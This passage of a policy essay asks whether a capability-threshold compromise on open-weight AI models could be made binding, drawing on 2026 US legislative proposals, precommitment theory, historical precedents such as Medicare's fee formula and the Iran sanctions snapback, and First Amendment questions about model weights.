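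The suspicion has a basis even if everyone is sincere. Suppose a law requires every model above a threshold, open or closed, to have safeguards that reliably stop dangerous use. The owner of a hosted model could comply and keep selling access, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A developer of open models would have to stop publishing until somebody invents safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

Advocates of restriction can reply that the law affects the two developers differently because their models carry different risks. That is a good argument about misuse, but it does not address the fear of concentrated power.

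### The petition on pacing AI

On 28 July, the day after Amodei's reply, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research if that became necessary. The petition had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and it had 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

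The petition commits nobody to slowing down now. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), counts this among its strengths, because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether the time to act has come. He reports that on the evening of 28 July the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff, based on LinkedIn headcounts.

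Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, objected to the vague wording that made this possible. The petition refers to buying time to "address emerging risks". Soares thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean the recent break-ins by AI models, while many signatories meant the possible destruction of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was the right choice.

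The petition therefore resembles a newly signed threshold compromise. People with different forecasts support preparation because they give up little by doing so, and they leave the condition for using the tools undefined. The petition does not mention open weights either. OpenAI could support both the letter and the petition in July without contradiction, but governments will have to decide, if they slow the leading laboratories, whether others may continue the same work with published models. OpenAI said it wanted to develop the tools with the open-source community, which would at least bring the people most affected into the discussion early.

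### The exemption for open models

After the industry protested, the administration backed away from sanctions and bans and turned to making American open models more competitive. On 4 August, officials showed AI companies the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and does not clearly define either condition. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

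This is nearly the reverse of a threshold compromise, because the government asks to examine models that their owners could withdraw but exempts open models, which nobody can withdraw. The exemption may be temporary. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies at the same meeting that they might extend the framework to open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the government was still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

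The summer's events support part of the deferred-conflict argument. The government had postponed choosing between openness and restriction, and by the time it faced the choice again, open models had become more valuable and more companies were ready to defend them. The letter gained 210 signatories in nine days. Officials then had to decide under pressure, with no agreed measure of danger.

A strong, cheap Chinese model set off the dispute, but no model had crossed a threshold. Trade, alleged theft and rivalry with China explain much of what followed. The attempts at restriction in 2025 are further evidence that a postponed dispute can return whenever one side sees an opening. The episode cannot show that a clear threshold would have failed, because the government never had one for open weights. A published threshold might have protected K3 in July, and it might have led to a much harder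 argument in August, when Z.AI released GLM-5.3 with cyber abilities close to those of Mythos Preview.

### The proposals before Congress

Congress has considered giving the government firmer powers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the day before the industry letter. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the bill's main requirements as independent audits and transparency reports for large frontier developers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom praised the bill for relying on competing independent verifiers instead of trying to write perfect rules in advance.

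The bill grew out of a broader draft from June. According to ArcaMax, that draft defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Officials can check revenue easily, but a revenue threshold could miss a small company that publishes a dangerous model, and a company may earn little from weights it gives away. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft also included voluntary federal testing and would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years.

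In September, senators were discussing a separate bill for the most advanced models. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would let the government stop a release and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. For open weights, it would also matter whether the developer could publish while the case was pending.

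By early December there were three major proposals, none of which had become law: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three therefore establish who judges a model and what happens if it is dangerous, which NTIA's advice did not.

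The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act differ in how early a regulator would step in, which matters most for open weights. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This suits open weights because nobody can recall them after release, but it is also what openness advocates fear most, because a regulator could keep a model closed by withholding approval. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator could still block a dangerous model, but the parties could dispute what counts as dangerous in each case, as they would have under NTIA's grid.

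The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine a model well before its planned release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is usually clear who was running a hosted model, but if the weights are open, a court might have to decide whether the original developer is responsible for a copy that somebody else has retrained. Holding developers liable for such copies could discourage them from publishing even models below any danger threshold.

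None of these powers would let an American regulator stop Moonshot or Z.AI from publishing a model in China. The regulator could restrict the model's use in the United States, but Amodei considered that measure useless against attackers. Timing is also a problem for the SAFE AI Act, because most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed. If open models remain four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, an ability that first appeared in a closed model on the day the act passed would reach an open model about a year before those provisions applied.

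## When precommitment holds and when it is undone

If Congress passed one of these bills, a later Congress could still repeal it just before a restriction took effect. Both sides of a threshold compromise therefore have reason to want precommitment, an action taken now that makes it difficult or impossible to change course later. Economists and political theorists have studied precommitment since the 1950s, and governments have tried it on doctors' fees, budget deficits, sanctions and slavery, with mixed results.

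### Binding oneself to move an opponent

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain power by giving up some of his own freedom of choice. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the basic idea in graduate school and then spent five years watching it at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer says he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to take $16,000 or keep the house.

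The seller's one way out is to offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and to threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet therefore works only if the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal. Schelling noted that a buyer could bet with so many people that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation.

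A promise to restrict a dangerous model is closer to what Schelling calls a threat, which the person making it will not want to carry out when the time comes. A government that restricts a valuable model hurts its own economy as well as the developer. Schelling warned that if the limits are vague, both sides will have an interest in finding that nobody has crossed them. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. But it had not fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's aid, and few people took the announcement seriously.

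Schelling proposed attaching the threat to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, such as carrying a weapon instead of using it. This reasoning supports defining a capability threshold by a named test and a passing score. But Schelling also thought it unwise to define a transgression by a single critical point. If someone does harm in many small steps, a small penalty for each step is more credible than a severe one at the end, because the person making the threat would be willing to carry out the first few penalties and would then be believed about the rest. AI models also improve in steps, and a threshold compromise attaches the whole penalty to one step. A developer can exploit this by making each release only slightly better than the last, so that no single release seems to deserve a drastic response.

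The person who receives a promise, unlike the target of a threat, must be able to enforce it. Schelling observed that the "right" to be sued lets corporations borrow money and sign contracts, because nobody would lend to a company that no court could force to repay. Openness advocates who accept a threshold likewise need some way to enforce the promise that models below it will stay open.

### Plans that are best only in advance

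Schelling's negotiators face an opponent, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that a government can need precommitment even when everyone agrees on the goal and the government is wise and well-meaning. Suppose it would be best if nobody lived on a certain flood plain, so the government announces that it will not build dams there. Once people have built houses, however, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams.

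Patents are another example. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it would be most efficient, but if inventors expected that, fewer of them would invent anything. In both cases, the plan that was best in advance is no longer the best choice later, because people have already acted on what they expected the government to do.

The mathematics needs only two periods. The government chooses policy π₁ now and π₂ later, people make decisions x₁ now and x₂ later, and S measures how well society does. People's first decision, x₁, depends partly on the later policy they expect. A government that chooses π₂ when the second period arrives treats x₁ as fixed. A government that could commit itself at the start would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁, which adds this term to its calculation:

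(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

A government does better by committing itself to a policy in advance if people's early decisions respond to the policy they expect and those decisions have a net effect on society, counting both their direct effects and their effects through later decisions.

An invented example applies this to open models. Publishing a model would bring society benefits worth 60, of which the developer gets 40, but without better safeguards it would also cause expected harm of 50. The developer could spend 10 on safeguards that remove the harm. If it doesn't, the government can restrict the model, for a net benefit of 0, or allow it, for a net benefit of 60 − 50 = 10, so it allows the model. The developer knows this beforehand and therefore doesn't pay for the safeguards.

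If the government could bind itself to restrict unsafe models, the developer would have a reason to invest in safeguards. If the safeguards were certain to work, society would get 60 − 10 = 50. If they work with probability q, society expects 60q − 10, which is more than the 10 it gets without the commitment only if q is above one-third. Below that, the commitment leaves society worse off, because the government will probably have to restrict a model it would rather have allowed. Nobody yet has safeguards for open weights that reliably survive fine-tuning, so q may be low. The commitment also matters only in a middle range of danger, because if the expected harm were 80, for example, the government would want to restrict the model anyway.

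As with the houses on the flood plain, each business that builds on open models makes the government less willing to cut off the others.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. For example, Congress might legislate rules for taxes and the money supply that take effect only after two years. A two-year wait before anyone could relax an AI threshold would outlast several generations of models. But if the threshold were in the wrong place, the mistake would last just as long.

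### Whether societies can bind themselves

The best-known example of precommitment is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Philosophers have long applied the story to politics. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes Spinoza's remark that kings follow Ulysses when they tell their judges to enforce the law even against the kings' own orders.

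In an earlier book, the political theorist Jon Elster did much to popularise the comparison between constitutions and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, but he came to doubt it. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* of Elster (2000), he credits the change to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding. He points out that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

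Kydland and Prescott describe a case that Seip's remark leaves out, in which a majority limits its own power for its own benefit. A majority of workers might choose a constitution that forbids them to seize capitalists' wealth, because capitalists who feel safe will invest more and wages will rise. Developers who want customers to trust them may have a similar reason to accept a limit.

For a threshold compromise, however, Seip's description is mostly right. Ulysses expected the Sirens' song to cloud his judgment, and Spinoza notes that he thanked his crew afterwards. Openness advocates who fear concentrated power do not expect their judgment to fail, and they will not thank anyone for enforcing the restriction. They want to bind restriction advocates until a model crosses the threshold, while restriction advocates want to bind them. Neither side can rely on the other's self-control, so the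 deal needs someone outside both camps to enforce it.

### Why a legislature can repeal its own promise

A law is the obvious way to bind both camps, but a legislature can usually repeal its own laws. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the US Supreme Court accepted as a general principle that one legislature cannot reduce the powers of the next. A statute that said "Congress may never repeal this limit" would therefore add little protection, since a later Congress could repeal that sentence along with the limit.

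The same case made an exception for contracts. Georgia's legislature had sold a large area of land in a deal tainted by bribery, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. The court ruled that because the sale was a contract, the state could not take the land back from people who had since bought it in good faith. A legislature can sometimes override a contract, but the government may then owe damages. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the court held the government liable for damages after Congress changed banking rules that regulators had promised to certain savings institutions. This liability is the government's equivalent of Schelling's right to be sued.

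A constitution binds more firmly than a statute because changing it takes more than an ordinary majority. In the United States, an amendment normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A country can leave a treaty, but other governments may object or retaliate.

People have long disputed whether anyone should have this power over the future. *Deciding not to decide* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2011) quotes Noah Webster's complaint in the 1780s that those who wrote perpetual constitutions claimed "a right to control the opinions of future generations". *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (Holmes, 1988) asks how a constitution two centuries old can be compatible with the consent of people alive today. One of Holmes's answers, which Ginsburg and Dixon also cite, is that a people cannot reach coherent decisions without some settled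 procedures. This is a good defence of fixed rules for elections and votes, but a weaker one of a fixed score on a test of hacking ability, since voters could change that score and still govern themselves.

### What happens if nobody passes a new decision

Even an ordinary law can be hard to repeal because several bodies have to agree. It therefore matters a great deal what the legal default is, meaning what happens if nobody passes a new decision.

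Suppose a decision needs the approval of three bodies, such as the House, the Senate and the president, and each agrees with a probability of one-half, independently of the others. A restriction that needs fresh approval when a model crosses the threshold then takes effect with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. If the restriction instead applies automatically unless all three bodies agree to cancel it, it survives with probability 87.5%, even though the politicians and their opinions are the same.

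Lobbying changes the odds, and the default determines how much lobbying is needed. The table assumes that a body that does not support the restriction will vote against it or vote to cancel it.

| Each body's chance of supporting the restriction | Takes effect if it needs fresh approval | Survives if all three must cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% in all three | 42.2% | 98.4% |
| 50% in all three | 12.5% | 87.5% |
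| 50% in two, 10% in the third | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| 25% in all three | 1.6% | 57.8% |
| 10% in all three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Lobbyists can stop a restriction that needs fresh approval by winning over just one body, but they have to win over all three to cancel an automatic one. In the third row, they have put all their resources into a single body and cut its support to 10%. That almost eliminates the chance of fresh approval, but the automatic restriction still survives more than three-quarters of the time.

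The calculation exaggerates the advantage of an automatic trigger in two ways. The first is that it treats the three bodies as independent, which real ones are not. If one party controls all three and they always vote together, a restriction takes effect half the time under either default. The advantage comes entirely from the chance that the bodies will disagree, so an industry that persuades both parties, or an emergency that unites them, can remove it.

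Opponents can also try again. If a restriction has an 87.5% chance of surviving each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 51% chance of surviving five and a 26% chance of surviving ten. Supporters of a restriction that needs fresh approval can try again too, but this helps them less with open weights, because a law passed on the fifth attempt cannot recall a model published before the first.

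### Medicare's automatic cuts to doctors' fees

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In 1997 Congress tried to control its spending on doctors' services with a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate, which set a yearly target linked to the growth of the economy. If spending rose above the target, the formula would automatically cut the fees Medicare paid doctors unless Congress passed a new law to stop the cut.

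The formula cut fees once, by about 5% in 2002. Doctors protested, and some warned that they would stop taking Medicare patients. From 2003 to 2014 Congress passed 17 laws to override further cuts. The House, the Senate and successive presidents did not decide independently. If each override had had a 12.5% chance of passing, the odds of 17 in a row would have been about one in two quadrillion. Doctors and older patients were well organised and mattered to both parties, while the benefit of lower fees was spread thinly across taxpayers and people who paid Medicare premiums.

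The formula also made each cut harder to accept than the last. It compared total spending with total targets over many years, so an override usually postponed the excess without erasing it. If spending on doctors' services was 5% over target and Congress cancelled the cut, the formula required a cut the next year to recover the same 5% plus any new excess. By early 2015 the scheduled cut was about 21%. Congress repealed the formula that April, by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate.

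The rule still had some use. While it was in force, Congress usually paid for the overrides with savings elsewhere, often in other parts of health care. Supporters of lower spending could not get the cut enforced, but they could bargain for something in exchange for waiving it. Congress was much less disciplined about paying for the repeal, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated would add $141 billion to deficits over about a decade.

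This case is worrying for capability thresholds because the rule was well designed. Its designers had chosen a numerical trigger, removed discretion from the officials who applied it and made the cut take effect by default. The rule still failed because nearly everyone who could cancel the cut wanted to.

### The European deficit rule

The countries that planned to share the euro agreed that a government's budget deficit should not normally exceed 3% of its country's yearly output. If one country borrowed heavily, the others might have to pay higher interest rates or rescue it. Germany pushed hardest for strict enforcement. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, a country that stayed above the limit could eventually be fined up to 0.5% of its yearly output.

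The trigger was numerical, but enforcement needed a series of new decisions. The European Commission made recommendations, and the member states' finance ministers voted on them. The most important steps needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, so a little over one-third could block them.

In 2003 France and Germany had deficits of around 4% of GDP. In November the Commission recommended stricter steps that could have led to fines. Too few ministers voted for them, and the ministers put the procedure on hold. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's, and several other ministers had reason to think they might be next. The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice. In 2004 the court annulled their decision to suspend the procedure on their own terms but did not order them to adopt the stricter steps. In 2005 governments made the pact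 more flexible.

After the debt crisis that began in 2009, the EU reversed the voting rule for fines. Under rules that took effect in December 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country counts as adopted unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. France and Germany probably could not have blocked a fine under this rule with the votes they had in 2003.

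The first serious test came in 2016, when ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission had to propose a penalty, and it proposed a fine of zero, citing both countries' reforms and difficult economic circumstances. The ministers accepted. The new voting rule had made it harder for ministers to stop a fine, but the Commission could still decide not to impose one, so political pressure only had to shift from the ministers to the Commission.

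An AI law could have the same weakness. If a restriction applies automatically once an agency declares that a model has crossed the threshold, lobbyists who can't win a vote to cancel the restriction will concentrate on the agency. The agency would often have more discretion than the Commission had, because a dangerous ability is harder to measure than a deficit.

### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

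The July 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contains the most ingenious use of a default among these cases. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Western governments feared that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt in the UN Security Council to restore the sanctions.

The negotiators therefore designed a process in which a veto would restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Under Resolution 2231, any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the old sanctions from returning, as they could have with new ones.

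The first attempt to use this "snapback" failed. The United States, which had left the agreement in 2018, gave notice in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Nearly all the Council's other members disagreed, and the UN did not treat the sanctions as restored. The rule specified what would happen after a valid notice but left unclear who could give one.

On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, far above the agreement's limit of 3.67%, and the snapback was due to expire on 18 October. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months also got four votes, and the sanctions returned that weekend.

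This is close to a controlled demonstration of how much a default matters. With the same 15 governments holding the same opinions, Russia or China could have vetoed a proposal for new sanctions, but neither could stop the old ones from returning.

Russia and China dispute that the snapback was valid and do not treat the restored sanctions as binding. They argue that the three European governments skipped the agreement's dispute procedure and had themselves failed to keep its terms. The default therefore settled the Council's official position without securing the cooperation of two major powers. The governments and companies that did enforce the sanctions still put pressure on Iran. Partial enforcement would be less useful against an open model, because if one country allows publication, the weights become available everywhere.

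The three governments also waited to use the snapback until they were about to lose the power to do so. Iran had openly exceeded the agreement's limits since 2019, but using the snapback would probably destroy what was left of the deal. A party with the power to declare a breach can always decide to put it off because of the consequences.

### Two American bargains over slavery

The US Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and another clause barred any amendment to that protection before then. According to Ginsburg and Dixon, southern delegates agreed to let Congress regulate trade by a simple majority, instead of two-thirds, in exchange for twenty years without interference in the slave trade. Some historians think the delegates expected the population to grow fastest in the south-west, giving the South the votes it needed by 1808, but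 it grew fastest in the north-west instead.

The Constitution's protection of the slave trade lasted its full term. In March 1807 Congress passed a ban on importing slaves, which took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. The dispute returned, as the deferred-conflict argument predicts, but Congress settled it quickly.

One reason was that most slaveholders could accept the result. Every state but South Carolina had already banned the importation of enslaved people from abroad. Slaveholders in Virginia, who sold people to planters further south, stood to gain if foreign traders could no longer compete. The ban also left slavery legal, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 900,000 in 1800 to nearly four million in 1860. Enslaved people had no say in the bargain, though they had far more at stake than anyone who negotiated it.

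The Constitution guaranteed only a period without a ban on importing slaves and left Congress to decide whether to impose one from 1808. Congress did so because the ban's supporters had the votes and its opponents had little to lose. A similar compromise on AI would guarantee a period of openness, followed by an ordinary vote on restriction.

In the Missouri Compromise of 1820, Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free state. It also banned slavery north of latitude 36°30′ in the rest of the Louisiana Purchase, the territory bought from France in 1803. The line was clear and the law had no expiry date, but Congress could repeal the ban as it could any ordinary law. For three decades the ban had little effect on slaveholders, because few American settlers lived in most of the land it covered.

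The conflict came when Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois wanted to set up a territorial government on that land, partly to help a railway to the Pacific. He needed southern votes, and southern senators demanded an end to the ban. If Kansas excluded slavery, Missouri would have free soil on three sides. In May 1854 Congress repealed the ban and let settlers decide whether to allow slavery. The House passed the bill by only 113 to 100. Settlers for and against slavery then fought each other in Kansas.

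About half of the northern Democrats in the House voted with the South, even though the North's population growth since 1820 should have strengthened the ban's supporters. A growing group helps protect a rule only if its members care more about keeping it than about their other alliances. Of the precedents, the Missouri line is the most similar to a threshold compromise that hasn't been tested yet. For 34 years people could have cited it as proof that a clear line settles a dispute, even though it had hardly restrained anyone.

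### When postponement helps

Ginsburg and Dixon do not regard postponement as a failure in itself. They studied constitutional clauses that name an issue but leave the decision to later legislators, usually with a phrase such as "as provided by law". About 59% of 981 national constitutions had such a clause for at least one of 120 subjects, including citizenship, voting and the choice of judges.

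They give two reasons to postpone a decision. One is that decisions are hard to reach when people are divided and short of time. In Kenya in 2010, a dispute over abortion nearly prevented the adoption of the new constitution, although the previous one had not mentioned the subject. The other is that the decision may turn out to be a mistake. South Africa's 1996 constitution required the state to widen access to land but left the method to parliament, which could then change its programmes as it learned which kinds of farming worked.

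Constitutions with more of these clauses tended to last longer. Each additional clause was associated with about a 5% lower risk of being replaced in a given year, after allowing for differences such as wealth and democracy. Vague wording was not significantly related to how long a constitution lasted. This is a correlation, and stable countries may find it easier to trust later legislators. But it fits the idea that people do better to say openly what they have postponed and who will decide it than to hide a disagreement behind vague language.

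Ginsburg and Dixon also describe deferrals that failed. Iraq's 2005 constitution left the division of oil revenue to a later law, which parliament had still not passed by 2010. Brazil's 1988 constitution needed 314 further laws by one count, but no party ever won a majority in Congress, and courts, presidents and state governments settled many of the questions instead. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed political parties, but the law to create them never took effect, and the resulting deadlock contributed to a coup in 1973.

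The length of the delay can also cause trouble. Iraq's constitution called for a review to produce proposals within four months, but the committee took nearly a year to form, and the same factions then had the same argument. Ginsburg and Dixon conclude that an early review may only move the conflict. A late review can fail because people have grown used to the arrangement and no longer want to reopen it. In *Living to Fight Another Day*, Dixon and Issacharoff (2016) found that courts in Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia had used delay successfully, but they too warn that it may only postpone an inevitable conflict.

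These cases suggest that postponement helps when useful evidence will arrive in time, the later decision-maker will be able to act, and the situation will be tolerable until then. To keep the situation tolerable, Ginsburg and Dixon recommend an interim default. Australia's constitution, for example, contained temporary rules for federal elections. Parliament replaced some of them after one year and others only after 17, and the delay did no harm because the country always had election rules in force.

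AI policy has no neutral interim arrangement of this kind. Staying open in the meantime risks releases that nobody can undo, while restricting access may entrench closed developers. In 2024, NTIA advised openness.

Leaving a question open lets later legislators use what they have learned, but it gives nobody a firm promise. An automatic threshold is a firmer promise, but its drafters have to decide now what evidence will justify a restriction they may never have seen tested. They can get some of both benefits by fixing now who will judge a model and what happens if nobody acts, and leaving the details of the tests to be updated as AI changes.

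### What separates the cases

Five conditions help explain why some of these rules took effect and others did not. The table is a rough assessment, and several entries are debatable. "Supporters" means the people who wanted the rule enforced.

| Rule | Clear trigger | Default favoured the rule | Judge without a stake | Bearable consequence | Supporters gained strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
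| Medicare formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 17 overrides, then repeal |
| EU deficit rule, 2003 | Mostly | No | No | Doubtful | No | Not enforced |
| EU deficit rule, 2016 | Mostly | Yes, once the Commission acted | Partly | Doubtful | No | Fine of zero |
| Iran snapback, 2025 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, for those with votes | Yes | Took effect; validity disputed |
| Protection of the slave trade to 1808 | Yes, a date | Yes | None needed | Yes | Not needed before 1808 | Lasted its full term |
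| Missouri line | Yes | Yes | None needed | Not by 1854 | In numbers, but not in unity | Repealed after 34 years |

A clear trigger and a favourable default were not enough. The Medicare formula and the Missouri line had both, yet Congress cancelled them. The snapback worked even though its trigger was vague and its judges had a stake in the outcome. Its main difference from the Medicare formula is who suffered. The fee cuts hurt doctors and worried older voters, whose support members of Congress needed, while the sanctions hurt Iran, which had no vote on the Council and whose friends there could not assemble a majority. A consequence therefore has to be bearable above all to those who can cancel it. Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause failed on this point because the company would have borne the burden and could also remove it.

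A rule is more likely to last if its supporters gain strength, because it needs defenders each time someone attacks it. Social Security, the American public pension, has raised its payments automatically with prices since 1975. Congress delayed one increase by six months in 1983 but has kept the rule. Tens of millions of people receive the increase each year and would punish anyone who took it away. A limit on AI is less likely to gain such defenders, because people may never notice the harm it prevented.

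Six episodes cannot establish how much each condition matters, especially since people remember dramatic failures better than rules that quietly work. The conditions also affect one another. A heavy consequence creates opponents who pressure the judge, and the judge then finds the trigger less clear than before. A lighter consequence might therefore do more to keep a rule in place than a more exact definition of the trigger.

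Even so, a limit on open weights would have to hold more firmly than any of these rules did. Congress could have let the Medicare cuts resume after any of its 17 overrides, and European ministers could return to a lapsed deficit rule the following year. But if a government suspends its limit for even a week, a developer can publish the weights in that time, and the government cannot recall them.

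## Ways to make an AI threshold binding

Earlier attempts at precommitment suggest that even a rule with a clear trigger will not last if the people who can cancel it find its consequences unbearable. Some of the devices in the table address this problem by changing who decides or what happens when nobody acts. Others make a restriction easier to accept or less necessary.

| Device | Who acts | What happens at the crossing | Weakness it addresses |
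|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction by default | A regulator | The developer may not publish until the regulator clears the model | Developers can publish while politicians argue |
| Independent judge | Auditors or a public institute | The judge rules by a fixed date and gives reasons | Developers judge their own models |
| Release clock | A regulator and defenders | Open release becomes lawful after a fixed period unless a stated test fails | A permanent restriction costs openness advocates too much |
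| Guarantees | The legislature | Models below the line stay open, and the restriction expires unless renewed | Openness advocates gain nothing by keeping the deal |
| Safer training | The developer | The model may stay below the line | Withholding a model is the only protection |

### Restriction by default

Under restriction by default, a developer may not publish the weights of a model above the threshold until a regulator clears it. Opponents of the restriction then need a new decision to lift it. If imposing the restriction required a new decision, they could prevent it by blocking that decision.

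The regulator would have to examine every model that might be above the threshold, including many that turn out to be harmless. Amodei has welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from testing. A training-compute threshold could serve as a first filter.

Openness advocates object to the default. AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce at a lower cost. It describes bipartisan proposals in Congress that would allow open release only for "frontier models with low risk" and make it a crime to upload or download the others. Some also distrust the companies that support testing. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) adds in its headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

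Others distrust the government. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected speech at risk. The order that took Fable 5 offline supports this worry, but it also supports writing the test into a rule, which would give officials less discretion than a private letter does.

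### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish model weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it happens. A licence requirement could be a prior restraint only if weights count as speech.

The best-known precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who needed the State Department's permission to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour because cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas. It declined to decide whether this was also true of object code, the version that machines run. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government settled, but other courts have adopted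 much of its reasoning.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights resemble object code. Programmers can read source code, but even an expert cannot learn what a model does by reading its billions of numbers. He allows for exceptions, such as when a restriction keeps people from using models at all or when someone publishes weights as a political protest. Rozenshtein generally supports open models, so he had no obvious reason to want this conclusion.

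Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* reaches a similar conclusion about SB 1047, the California bill that the governor later vetoed. It argues that the state may restrict model weights because of what they can do. The state could not reject every developer's safety certificate unread, or deliberately set a standard that nobody could ever meet. But a safety rule would not be unconstitutional just because developers can't meet it yet. The essay compares this to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. This point matters for open models because nobody yet has safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning.

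TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) takes the opposite side on what models write, arguing that "we protect speech precisely because it is powerful". If courts agree, they may treat a test of a model's answers as a rule about the content of speech. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a rule about biological weapons could meet that standard. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. They are less sure that courts would accept loss of control as a reason. Mark and Scher support approval rules for AI but also set out the arguments against their position.

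The Supreme Court has not decided whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. Mark and Scher list four protections: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The first three would improve a threshold compromise even if the Constitution did not require them. The fourth conflicts with restriction advocates' demand that developers prove a model is safe.

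*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests how to reconcile advocates of restriction and openness. The Supreme Court required censors to approve a film within a short, fixed period or go to court to stop it. Similarly, a regulator could automatically hold back a model for, say, 60 days, then have to defend any longer restriction before a judge. Restriction advocates would get time to test the model, and openness advocates would have assurance that the regulator could not keep it closed by doing nothing.

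Somebody outside the court's reach can easily defeat such an order, as another case shows. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Mark and Scher recount that the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An American court's order blocking an open model could fail in the same way as soon as someone abroad publishes a comparable one.

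### What export controls can reach

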